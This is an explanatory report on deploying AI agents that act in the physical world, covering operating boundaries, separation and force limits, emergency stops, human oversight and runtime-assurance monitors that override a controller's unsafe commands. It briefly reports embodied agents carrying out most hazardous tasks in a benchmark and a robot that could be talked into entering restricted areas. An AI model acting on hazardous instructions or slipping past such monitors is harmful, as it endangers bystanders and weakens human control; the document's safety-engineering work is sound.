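# Deploying AI agents in the physical world: operating boundaries, human oversight and delegation

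## What is different about an AI agent that acts in the physical world?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and carrying them out through tools or machines. A physical agent is an AI agent whose actions move, heat, cut or otherwise change physical things. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse robots that work out their own routes, and programs that adjust the valves of a chemical plant. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its tasks. It need not be the maker. One company may build the machine, another supply the model and a third customise the product before an owner puts it to use, according to an opinion article in Fair Observer.

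An AI agent that acts in the physical world differs from both a chatbot and a conventional industrial robot. A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do about it. A conventional industrial robot exerts physical force, but an engineer has programmed its movements in advance. *Physical AI*, a long survey of the field (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), gives the example of an arm that repeats a fixed welding path. The arm may use its sensors to correct small position errors very precisely, but it makes no choices about the task. An AI agent could control the same arm, but it would be given a result to reach, and nobody would specify its movements beforehand. It would choose a grip based on what its cameras show and try another if it detected that the first had failed.

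The Shanghai team treats this as a continuum, running from fixed automation through feedback control and adaptable robots to machines that pursue goals. Most robots are still near the low end. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Google DeepMind's announcement of its newest robot models, Parada (2026) writes that most robots either follow pre-programmed sequences or have a person driving them remotely.

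Sources also differ on how much of the machine counts as the agent. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call Google's planning model alone "a physical agent". In *Physical AI*, the agent also includes the equipment that executes a decision and the measurements that check its result, so a planner alone does not qualify. The second definition is more useful to a deployer because, as Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, the same perception software can be harmless on its own and hazardous once someone connects it to motors.

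### From an instruction to a moving pallet

Suppose a supervisor tells a forklift agent to "take this pallet to bay 4". The order leaves out most of what the machine needs to know, including exactly where the pallet is, whether bay 4 is empty, which route is clear and what counts as finished. A planning model, typically a language model that also takes in images, fills in these details and breaks the job into steps: drive to the pallet, lift it, drive to the bay, set it down. In a simulated warehouse, *PIP-LLM* (2025) turned an order in plain English (shelf 1 full of product 1, shelf 4 empty, and so on) into a numbered list of moves for 12 robots. Each move named two shelves, a product and an amount.

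Planning is the slow stage. According to *Physical AI*, dividing tasks among machines happens over minutes or hours. A planner that guides one robot through one job works faster. The one in *NebulaVLA* (2026), a research system for robots that handle objects, updates its guidance about ten times a second.

Each step then goes to a learned skill, often a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that takes camera images and a short instruction and outputs movements. In the system Google DeepMind (2025) describes, the planner passes each step as a sentence in ordinary language. Hansen and Xu describe a newer arrangement in which developers register skills and navigation software as tools, which the planner calls much as an office agent calls a search engine. This level works in fractions of a second. It runs about 20 times a second in *NebulaVLA*, and the humanoid maker Figure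 reports 200 times a second for its own robot in *Introducing Helix 02*.

A motion controller runs below the skill. It compares where each joint or wheel is with where it should be and corrects the difference, 1,000 times a second in Figure's design. Motors, valves and brakes turn the corrections into force. Figure's rates come from the company itself and don't measure how well the robot performs. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that Figure had published neither error rates nor the number of attempts behind its demonstration.

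A real pallet-mover shows the lower half of the chain more clearly. *ADAPT* (Huemer, Murschitz and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated off-road forklift that weighs about 1.7 tonnes and can lift up to 1.5 tonnes. It has no language model. A person marks the loading and unloading areas and specifies which pallets go where, and how many. A behaviour tree, a branching scheme of checks and actions, puts the operations in order. Neural networks find the pallets, a path planner draws the route, and a motion controller follows it. All of this runs on an industrial PC, which sends commands to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer used to run factory machinery. The PLC handles tasks that must be done within milliseconds. It sends the hydraulic drive a pulsed signal that controls the flow of fluid, which sets the speed of the wheels.

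The PLC also handles the emergency stop, which is the fastest way to halt the forklift. The stop doesn't depend on the planner above the PLC, which interprets the job, so it would work just as well if the planner were producing faulty plans or had crashed.

Huemer and colleagues considered using language models for the planning, but judged that even hybrids of language models and classical planners could not yet run reliably for long periods. Google has since claimed progress, though perhaps less than it sounds. Parada reports tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, whereas a warehouse shift lasts eight hours.

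Speed makes it difficult to use one model for everything. Figure's earlier *Helix* announcement describes a trade-off between models that understand images and language, which are "general, but not fast", and the policies that move robots, which are fast and narrow. Stacking one on the other does not solve the problem by itself, because if both levels run in step, the slow one limits the fast one, as *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (2025) explains. Many designers therefore let each level run at its own rate, but the fast level can then end up acting on an outdated plan. *ZimaBlue* (2026) describes one system that reuses the planner's output over several rounds of action and has to adjust it to the latest camera view as it acts.

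### Agents with a body, with a plant, and with a telephone

Robots, road vehicles and drones have their own bodies, so a deployer can see where the agent is, measure its speed, and put a fence around it.

Other agents control existing equipment rather than a mobile robot. *Physical AI* describes a traffic system that reads detectors around a city, changes the timing of the signals and measures how the traffic responds. It also describes a learned controller that used an experimental fusion reactor's magnets to shape the plasma inside. The physical reach of such an agent is whatever its commands can open, close, heat or switch, and any damage may occur far from the computer that issued them.

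The remaining form is acting through other people, which is easy to overlook. An agent that manages a shop can send a purchase order that brings a lorry to the door, or message an employee, who then carries crates down to the cellar. On a strict reading this is a digital agent, since its immediate actions are messages, and *Physical AI* classifies software that only recommends what others should do in the same way. But the same survey defines an agent's boundary by who has command authority, which outcomes can be observed, and what responsibility falls to people. If the staff normally do what the messages tell them, the agent has command authority in practice, and carrying a crate involves the same physical risk whoever ordered it. The person who receives an order is a safeguard only if he or she knows enough to refuse it and is free to do so.

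### Why physical action is harder to govern

Much safety work on language models consists of checking text. A text filter would not flag "Take this pallet to bay 4", but the instruction is dangerous if an electrician is kneeling in bay 4. Feng and colleagues make the general point that guardrails for text do not check whether an action suits the machine's mechanics or its surroundings. Somebody has to check the action itself, in the place where it will happen.

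Mistakes are also harder to undo in the physical world. A developer can restart a simulation from a saved state, but *Physical AI* notes that physical systems mostly lack an exact and easy reset, and a spilled chemical or contaminated sample may be impossible to restore. This is a difference of degree, since a forklift can retrieve a pallet it left in the wrong bay, while an office agent cannot reverse the leak of a customer database. Feng and colleagues go further and call physical actions typically irreversible, which is why they treat recovery after a failure as a separate property from resistance to failure. The main difference is that some physical mistakes injure people.

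Meanwhile the world does not wait for the computation to finish. A chatbot that takes ten seconds over an answer is merely slow. For a robot, *Physical AI* adds up the delay roughly as follows:

total delay = perception + state estimation + choice of action + communication + actuation

When the stages overlap, adding up how long each one takes is not enough. The important measure is how old the information is when the machine acts on it. A forklift moving at walking pace, about 1.4 metres a second, travels 7 millimetres between commands that arrive 200 times a second. If it has to wait one second for a planner, it travels 1.4 metres. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 identifies the key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. This measures error in timing an event, not reaction time, but a second early or late is a long time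 near a moving load. They also report that the model halts a humanoid robot when a person is near and resumes once the area is clear. That would be a useful extra layer of protection, but it seems unlikely to be enough on its own.

An AI agent in the physical world can affect people who never chose to use it, such as a pedestrian beside a delivery robot, whereas someone using a chatbot chose to open it and can close it again. Dangerous machines around bystanders are not new. Huemer and colleagues cite an older estimate that material-handling equipment, driven by people, causes a third of all deaths on construction sites. But with a machine like their forklift, which has no seat, a bystander may have no driver to make eye contact with.

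Hardware also changes after it is tested. Lenses get dirty, tyres wear and joints loosen. *Physical AI* reports that the same control software may perform very differently on two arms of unequal precision, or in two workshops with different lighting. A good test result therefore applies only to one machine in one condition, and the test needs repeating. Software can catch some faults. The *ADAPT* forklift, for example, discards a satellite position that jumps by more than half a metre. Other gaps are deliberate. The forklift runs explicit obstacle detection when it drives forwards, but its builders judged this inessential in reverse, when it only loads and unloads. That may well be reasonable on a site where everyone knows about the limitation, but it would be reckless in a public car park.

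Finally, stopping a machine does not always make it safe. Stopping is usually right for a slow forklift on level ground, but a drone that cuts its motors falls. A humanoid robot stays upright only because its controller keeps correcting its balance, and a gripper that loses power may drop whatever it holds. A car that halts in the fast lane creates a new hazard for the traffic behind it, and shutting down one pump in a chemical plant may let heat or pressure build up elsewhere. Stopping machines like these is itself an action that somebody has to plan for.

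### Where the person stands

People who write about automation classify human oversight by the human's position relative to the loop, the machine's cycle of sensing and acting.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. *Physical AI* mentions a robot that plans its own route but needs authorisation before any safety-critical handling. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. On-site operators of the *ADAPT* forklift, for example, follow its state on a tablet, and workers can step in when something looks wrong, after which the machine carries on. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or watches the agent's actions, and people find out what happened afterwards, as when a robot vacuum cleaner goes round an empty flat.

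These labels describe individual decisions better than whole machines. A supervisor may approve the trip to bay 4 and then watch the drive, but no one could approve each correction to the wheels. A buyer therefore learns little from a supplier's promise of a "human in the loop" without knowing which decision the human makes and how much time they have to make it. A Fair Observer contributor argues that when a system acts faster than humans can react, its designers should not pretend that a supervisor watching it is enough.

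In a hybrid approach, the model asks for human help only when it is uncertain. Parada describes a test of whether a planning model does this. The approach spares people many pointless approvals, but they see only the cases the model flags, so nobody reviews the mistakes it makes confidently.

Before the forklift moves, its deployer has three sets of choices to make. The first is the limits on where, when, how fast, how forcefully and with what authority the agent may act. These include its operational design domain (the written conditions in which the system is designed to work) and its minimal risk condition (the stable state it goes to when it cannot safely carry on). The second is human oversight, which covers which decisions wait for a person, who watches the rest, and whether that person could act in time. The third is delegation, which covers what task and authority the agent receives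 and who is responsible for the result. These choices depend on each other. A forklift that cannot leave a fenced aisle or exceed walking pace needs less supervision than one that can drive anywhere in the yard, and if the supervisor could never react in time, the limits have to prevent the accidents that the supervisor cannot.

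## How are an agent's operating boundaries set?

Whoever sets an operating boundary must choose a quantity to limit, give it a value, and decide how to detect when the machine reaches that value. An engineer can test a limit such as "no faster than 0.3 metres a second when the laser scanner detects anyone within 2 metres", which specifies all three, unlike "drive carefully near people".

Some boundaries describe the surroundings, such as the place, the weather, the state of the floor and the people present. A forklift can't change these conditions, so it can only detect and respond to them. Physical limits apply to the machine's speed, force and distance from people. Limits on authority cover the tasks an agent may take on, the tools it may use, the money it may spend and the people it may instruct.

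An agent that runs a shop through purchase orders and messages has no speed or force of its own, so its boundaries are almost all limits on its authority. It is easy to leave gaps in these limits. A cap of £200 per order still allows ten orders of £190, so the agent also needs a daily spending limit. Permission to message staff should state what the agent may ask them to do. Otherwise, an agent that is allowed to ask a cashier to restock the crisps could also ask her to do something riskier, such as climb a ladder.

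One boundary can partly substitute for another. For example, when a wet floor lengthens the forklift's braking distance, the deployer can either close the aisle or lower the speed limit until the floor dries.

### Writing an operational design domain

The practice of writing down permitted conditions comes from road vehicles. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of driving automation from the engineering body SAE International, calls these conditions the operational design domain (ODD). They include restrictions on geography, environment and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A car may be physically able to drive in snow that is outside its ODD, but its designers don't vouch for it there. Only Level 5, the highest level of automation in J3016, has no such limits.

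ISO 34503 (2023), an international standard for specifying operational design domains (ODDs), groups operating conditions under three headings. Scenery covers roads, junctions and fixed structures. Environmental conditions include weather, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements include other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. The standard was made for roads, but the headings also work well enough for a hospital corridor.

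The writer works through the headings for one site and gives each condition a range with a unit, so "good lighting" becomes "at least 50 lux at floor level". Each range then needs a sensor that detects when conditions leave it, or a procedure where no sensor exists. The short ODD below is for a wheeled robot that carries linen and meals between hospital departments. The figures are illustrative, and a real hospital would derive its own from a risk assessment and tests.

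| Condition | Permitted range | What detects an exit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped corridors and lifts on floors 1 to 3; no wards or operating theatres | Position on the map, checked against a marker at each door | Stop before the door and request a new route |
| Floor | Dry, slope no more than 5% | Wheel-slip and tilt sensors; cleaners close a corridor on the map before mopping | Slow to 0.3 m/s and leave the corridor |
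| Light | At least 50 lux | Light sensor | Slow to 0.3 m/s and park in the nearest bay |
| People | No more than 6 within 5 m | Laser scanner | Wait at the side of the corridor |
| Own speed | No more than 1.0 m/s | Wheel encoders | Brake |
| Load | No more than 40 kg, lid closed | Load cell and lid switch | Do not depart |
| Wireless link | No gap longer than 2 s | Timer | Park in the nearest bay |
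| Building | No fire alarm or medical emergency | Signal from the alarm panel; pause button for staff | Clear the corridor and park |

The floor entry has two detection methods because each is weak. A cleaner may forget to close the corridor, and a slip sensor only responds once the wheels have started to slip. Some conditions have no sensor. A robot can't detect that a corridor leads to an isolation room, for example, so ward staff would have to close that corridor by hand.

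The hospital would add a few lines on authority. The robot might accept jobs only from people with staff badges. It could call lifts, open listed doors and ask people to step aside, but not spend money. The document must also include a rule for conditions it doesn't mention, such as a corridor full of parked beds. The safer rule is to treat them as outside the ODD. Testers then need to try conditions in combination, since six people in dim light may be harder for the robot than six people or dim light alone.

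### Keeping a moving machine away from people

How far apart must a person and a moving robot stay? ISO/TS 15066 answers this for industrial arms. It is a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), published in 2016 as ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*. Under its method of speed and separation monitoring, the robot may keep moving while the gap to the nearest person leaves it room to stop before contact. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give the required gap as a sum of distances. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* expresses the same sum in speeds and times, which condenses to:

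S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react and T_s the time the robot then takes to stop. The person keeps walking during both times, but the robot travels at full speed only during the reaction time and then covers a braking distance, S_s. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in measuring the two positions. Bricher and Müller explain that if the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it must assume 1.6 metres a second, or 2.0 when the person is within half a metre.

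Take an arm moving at 1.0 metre a second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, a braking distance of 0.15 metres, C of 0.2 metres and Z of 0.1 metres:

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.19 metres

Now suppose the arm can't react until an AI model has spent one second working out whether a person is there. T_r rises to 1.1 seconds and nothing else changes:

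S = 1.6 × 1.4 + 1.0 × 1.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 3.79 metres

One second of computing adds 2.6 metres to the required separation, because the person and the arm keep approaching each other during that second. Slowing the arm removes only part of that distance. Even an arm that barely moves would need about 2 metres of separation, mostly to cover how far a person walks while the model computes.

Designers can also reverse the calculation to find the highest safe speed at the current distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. If the arm in the example always brakes at the same rate, it can safely approach a person 0.8 metres away at up to about half a metre a second. With the extra second of delay, it would need to have stopped long before the person came that close.

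A slow model may choose a robot arm's next job, but the function that detects a person and stops the arm can't wait for it. Even a fast model wouldn't automatically qualify for this role, because stopping the arm is a safety function, meaning a machine function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Bricher and Müller point out that the standards for such functions require worst-case reaction times, not just averages, and evidence of how the hardware behaves when it fails.

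Bricher and Müller tried four neural-network methods of locating people around a robot arm that was tightening screws on an engine block. The delay in locating a person added less than 1.4 metres to the required gap between person and arm. The job ran more than 15% faster with the best method than with an ordinary safety laser scanner, partly because the gap for the scanner had to include a larger intrusion distance. But one method failed to detect the person in certain poses, and some position errors exceeded half a metre beyond about 5 metres from the camera. The trial involved only one person and one task, and Bricher and Müller state that their system is not certified for safety.

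The time saving came from letting the network's output permit higher speeds. This is risky because the arm could then move fast near a person the network has missed. If the network could only lower the arm's speed below the certified scanner's limit, missing a person would leave the arm within that limit. The deployer would lose the time saving but would not have to prove that the network never misses anyone.

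The separation calculation now has a firmer place in the rules. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, absorbs most of ISO/TS 15066. The contents of Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), list separation distance in a normative annex, which forms part of the requirements.

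The hospital robot falls outside ISO 10218, which covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Hartmann and colleagues also list service robots for the public and applications on mobile platforms among Part 1's exclusions. The hospital's engineers can therefore use the standard's calculations but can't claim compliance with it. ISO 25874, a standard for what industrial and service robots have in common, was still a working draft in January 2026, according to *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a listing by Albania's standards directorate (DPS).

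They would also have to repeat the calculation as the machine ages. If worn brakes raised the stopping time in the first example from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the braking distance would grow to 0.25 metres and the required gap to 1.61 metres. A protective field set at 1.2 metres at installation would then be too small, although it would look the same.

### Limiting the force of contact

Sometimes a person and a robot have to work on the same object, and no gap is possible. The alternative is power and force limiting, in which the robot may touch a person but only gently enough to stay within limits for the part of the body it touches. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* explains how a force limit becomes a speed limit. The calculation treats the body region as a spring with stiffness k and a maximum permitted force F_max. The most energy the spring can absorb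 within that limit is F_max² / 2k. Setting this equal to the energy of the collision gives:

v_max = F_max / √(k × m), where m = (m_r × m_h) / (m_r + m_h)

The terms m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body region, roughly the mass of each that takes part in the collision. For example, if the force limit is 140 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, and the effective masses are 10 kilograms for the arm and 40 for the person's trunk, the arm may move at up to about 0.31 metres a second. If the arm picks up something that raises its effective mass to 40 kilograms, the speed limit drops to 0.20 metres a second.

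Limits should cover pressure as well as force, since the same push hurts more through a screwdriver tip than through a padded palm. Bricher and Müller measured both at five speeds, ten times each. When the arm moved towards the operator, the permitted speed depended mostly on force. When it moved downwards and could squeeze a hand against a surface, the permitted speed also depended on pressure. They used the limits for a trapped body part, which are stricter than those for a brief bump.

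For this reason, ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" in Part 2. Only a whole application, including its tool, workpiece and program, can qualify as collaborative. An arm that is otherwise safe becomes dangerous with a knife in its gripper. This is a particular problem for AI agents, because an agent that chooses its own objects and grips can create an application that nobody has measured. The deployer would have to limit which objects the agent may pick up, or set a speed that is safe for the most dangerous object it could pick up.

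The new edition is less strict about contact limits than about separation. Part 2 puts the limits and the method of measuring them in informative annexes, which offer guidance. The body of the standard still has clauses on force limiting and on verifying the limits.

### What the machine does at a boundary

Many systems begin to respond before a limit is reached. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors a protective field around the robot and a wider warning field around that. The robot runs at normal speed while both fields are empty. As a person crosses the warning field towards the robot, its speed falls linearly, reaching zero at the edge of the protective field. If the fields ended 1.2 and 2.2 metres from the robot, it would run at half speed when a person stood 1.7 metres away.

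A robot like this can speed up again when the person leaves, because the scanner covers the whole area. A light curtain, a row of beams across an opening, detects a person only while they are passing through it, so it cannot detect someone already standing inside, beside the machine. In the humanoid work cell described in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the robot therefore stays stopped until an operator has cleared the area and confirmed the reset.

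When a machine can't continue its task at all, it goes to its minimal risk condition, which for a driverless car often means pulling over. But the right choice depends on what has just happened, which the car may misjudge. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because it misread the situation and pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

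The hospital robot needs more than one minimal risk condition for a similar reason. During a fire alarm, it should clear the corridor and park in a bay, because a 40-kilogram load in an escape route is a hazard. If its laser scanner fails, it should brake on the spot instead of driving anywhere, because a minimal risk condition is useful only if the machine can reach it with whatever still works. If both happen together, someone has to push the robot out of the way, so its brakes need a manual release.

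Engineers also distinguish stops by what happens to the power. EN 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories. A Category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and Category 2 halts the machine but leaves the power on. Category 0 suits the forklift, while a gripper holding a heavy part overhead may need Category 2 or a mechanical brake.

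### Machines that fall when the power goes off

Ordinary machine safety assumes that a machine without power is safe. This assumption fails for walking robots, a problem that Ding and colleagues at Siemens call the "fail-passive gap". A two-legged robot falls when its power is cut, so its safe state is standing still upright, which requires its software, sensors and motors to keep working.

In a purpose-built cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres, a Unitree G1 humanoid picked up a one-inch cube and put it down elsewhere. A light curtain and an emergency button fed a certified safety controller, which sent the stop command by radio. Software on the robot then commanded the balance controller to keep the robot standing still. Everything up to the radio link used established parts and methods. In the Siemens emergency-stop design used as a reference, the last step is a pair of switches that cut the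 power, with about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours of operation. The humanoid's last step is a proprietary balance controller, for which nobody has established a failure rate.

The stop was also slow. The mechanical part took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds, and Ding and colleagues put the worst total response at about 1.1 seconds, using the measured radio delay of at most 39 milliseconds. With the 192 milliseconds that the system allows before it declares the link lost, the total is nearer 1.3 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about 2 metres, which is more than the cell's shorter side, even without counting any distance the robot walks towards them. The robot may also have one foot in the air when it receives the command and have to finish its step before stopping. If it brakes too hard, it can fall over.

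Ding and colleagues interrupted communications in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time, though twelve successes in twelve trials are still compatible with a true failure rate of around 20%. The researchers kept the robot's own obstacle detection out of the safety case because they had not shown that it was reliable or independent of other parts.

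NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference, Operators Struggle to Stop* (2026) reported that a humanoid robot at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs after its remote-control link reportedly failed. The report relied on video circulating online. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) also reported a humanoid rolling on the floor there, citing footage from the Chinese portal Cnwest. The collapse is therefore fairly well supported, but the lost link is much less certain because neither report included an explanation from the manufacturer.

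A columnist for Mint, who wrote that staff had to pin the robot down to switch it off, argued that household robots need a hardware switch that cuts power to movement. That would be the right way to stop a robot already thrashing on the floor, but it could be wrong for one standing beside a child, because the robot would fall. A humanoid probably needs both a controlled standstill and a power cut, and a reliable way to choose between them.

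No published ISO standard yet covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and the service-robot standard, ISO 13482, doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISS's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute, shows it as a working draft in June 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft under consultation, so its contents may still change. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by a supplier on the working group, describes a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would end in mid-2028.

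Even then, the standard might not apply to a case like the one in Beijing. The draft excludes non-industrial environments and robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. Rules for integrating balancing robots into a workplace are due in a separate Part 2.

### Places nobody can describe in advance

One objection is that this approach works in a factory cell but fails in a street or a home. An ODD is a finite list, and an open environment produces situations that nobody thought to list, such as a child under a bedsheet or a newly cleaned glass door. ISO acknowledges in Part 2 that it cannot list every significant hazard, even for industrial robots. A related commercial objection is that AI agents are attractive because they can cope with unfamiliar situations, and a tight ODD keeps them out of those situations.

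An operational design domain (ODD) doesn't have to name every hazard, because it can list the permitted conditions and treat everything else as outside the domain. But this only works when the machine can detect that it has left those conditions, and a robot with no sensor for glass won't detect a glass door. Physical limits are more dependable here because they don't require anyone to foresee the cause of an accident. A light arm moving at 0.2 metres a second is unlikely to injure a child hidden under a bedsheet, even if it never detects the child.

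A practical approach is to start in places that people can describe. Wood reports in *Embodied AI steps out of the lab but scaling challenges remain* that the Chinese company Galbot has deployed more than 1,000 robots in shops, logistics sites and pharmacy chains. Its chief strategy officer said that they do well in known or semi-structured settings but struggle in unfamiliar ones, so the company is concentrating on the former. Grab, a Singapore technology company, tests in simulation and then with a few robots before expanding. These are the companies' own accounts, and the number of robots deployed isn't evidence of safety. Galbot's statement that its robots struggle in unfamiliar settings is more credible, because a supplier has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

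Starting small is sound advice for a deployer, but that doesn't mean the list can eventually grow to cover a street. Familiar places also change. On the night of a major accident, conditions in a hospital corridor differ from those in which the robot passed its tests, and the ODD above would require the robot to park until the emergency was over. That seems acceptable if the only result is late linen, but less so if the wards have come to depend on the robot for blood.

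Boundaries are even harder to set in homes. The Mint columnist points out that a robot needs to use force to carry a suitcase. A robot that strong can't rely on gentle contact alone, so its safety has to come from detecting people and conditions, and both are hardest to specify in a home. A cautious approach would be to allow slow, light machines into homes first and keep the strong ones in places with trained adults and a marked floor.

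## What keeps an agent inside its boundaries?

A deployer can keep an agent within its limits in three ways. It can instruct the agent through prompts, written rules or training. It can withhold permissions, such as a door key or a login for the payment system. It can also add a separate enforcement mechanism that blocks or replaces a dangerous action, whatever the agent decides.

Instructions can express almost any limit, including ones that no sensor could detect, such as "don't wake the patients". But they work only if the agent understands, remembers and follows them. The hospital robot might misread a sign on a ward door, or believe a visitor who claims to be a doctor. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark, SafeAgentBench, in which even the most cautious agent refused only 10% of hazardous tasks.

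More capable models may refuse more often, but a deployer can't rely on that. The limits that protect people should hold even when the agent ignores them.

Permissions don't depend on the agent's cooperation. If a robot's badge doesn't open the ward door, a visitor can't talk it into entering the ward, though it could still ask a nurse to hold the door. But permissions don't control how the agent uses its access, so a robot allowed in a corridor can still run into someone there. The maker also can't set permissions in advance for every customer. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, points out that a safety test of an AI model doesn't address what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

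Enforcement can prevent the collision in the corridor. A safety scanner that slows the robot near people works even if the planner's output is completely wrong. But the scanner reacts only to what it can measure, so it would not stop the robot from serving a dessert with nuts to a patient who is allergic to them.

### A backup that can take over

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet went into a dive. A recorded voice in the cockpit told him to pull up, and his instructor radioed three times telling him to recover, but he was unconscious and could not follow either instruction. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

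*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, in which a separate mechanism checks a controller's commands during operation and changes the unsafe ones. The mechanism doesn't depend on whether the controller is a person, a conventional program or a neural network. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, applies the idea to functions too complex for engineers to verify by the usual methods.

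The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. It pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). Engineers traditionally certify two parts in advance, the backup and the module that determines when to switch to it (*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2017).

Suppose a forklift uses this design and checks its planner's commands ten times a second:

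1. The planner proposes a command, such as "hold this speed and steer left".
2. The monitor reads the forklift's position and speed, and predicts where the command would take it by the next check.
3. It calculates whether the backup, in this case the brakes, could still stop the forklift safely from there.
4. If so, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup takes over at once, while it still has room to work.
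5. The planner gets control back when a release condition is met.

The simplest release condition is that the danger has passed. But control may then switch rapidly between planner and backup, which can wear out the machine. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter. In a latched system, the backup instead keeps control until it has finished a manoeuvre or a person has looked at the problem.

This approach suits AI agents mainly because engineers have to verify only the small parts. Hobbs and colleagues note that this job gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when the controller changes. This matters because the models change often. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. By 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) had introduced its successor as the company's most capable model for turning images and language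 into robot movements. A deployer who had to repeat a full safety assessment for each release would rarely finish before the next release.

Keeping an agent inside its boundaries depends on having a backup that works. A forklift can brake and an aeroplane can circle, but a humanoid has to keep its balance, and nobody has established a failure rate for the balance controller in the Siemens trial. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) offers a partial solution. It proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup, so the backup itself can be a neural network. In one of its case studies, neural networks flew groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. For a humanoid, engineers would still need a way to predict whether a given movement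 ends in a fall.

People switch off a monitor that intervenes too often. The F-16 system's designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm", then "do not interfere", and last "prevent collisions". To find out what counted as interference, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided the system should step in only within the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. One pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

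Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, which can reopen needlessly without much harm, as long as they never close on someone. A warehouse forklift is probably somewhere in between. If it stops every time dust drifts past the scanner, the staff will find a way to disable the scanner. The deployer should therefore count false stops as well as missed ones.

### A cart approaching a wall

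The check in the third step is easiest to follow with a cart rolling straight towards a wall. A cart at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v² / 2a to stop. If the wall is d metres away, the highest safe speed is therefore:

v_max = √(2ad)

If an agent can brake at 2 metres per second squared and is 1 metre from a wall, its speed limit is √(2 × 2 × 1) = 2 metres per second. At a quarter of a metre, the limit is 1 metre per second.

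A machine can be certain to break a rule before it has broken it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can't be stopped in time by any command. They therefore distinguish the states that obey the rule now from the smaller set of states in which the machine can continue to obey it. A monitor that only checks whether the car has hit the wall would detect the problem too late to prevent the crash.

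This is why the monitor has to check one step ahead. Suppose the cart is 1 metre from the wall, moving at 1.9 metres a second, and the planner's next command is to hold that speed. The cart is still within the limit for that distance, which is 2 metres a second. But by the next check, a tenth of a second later, it would be 0.81 metres from the wall, where the limit is 1.8. The monitor has to reject the command and brake now, which stops the cart about 10 centimetres from the wall.

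Delay lowers the limit, as it did in the separation example. If the brakes respond a tenth of a second late, the highest safe speed at 1 metre drops from 2 to about 1.8 metres a second. If the cart must wait one second for an AI model before it brakes, the limit is about 0.8 metres a second.

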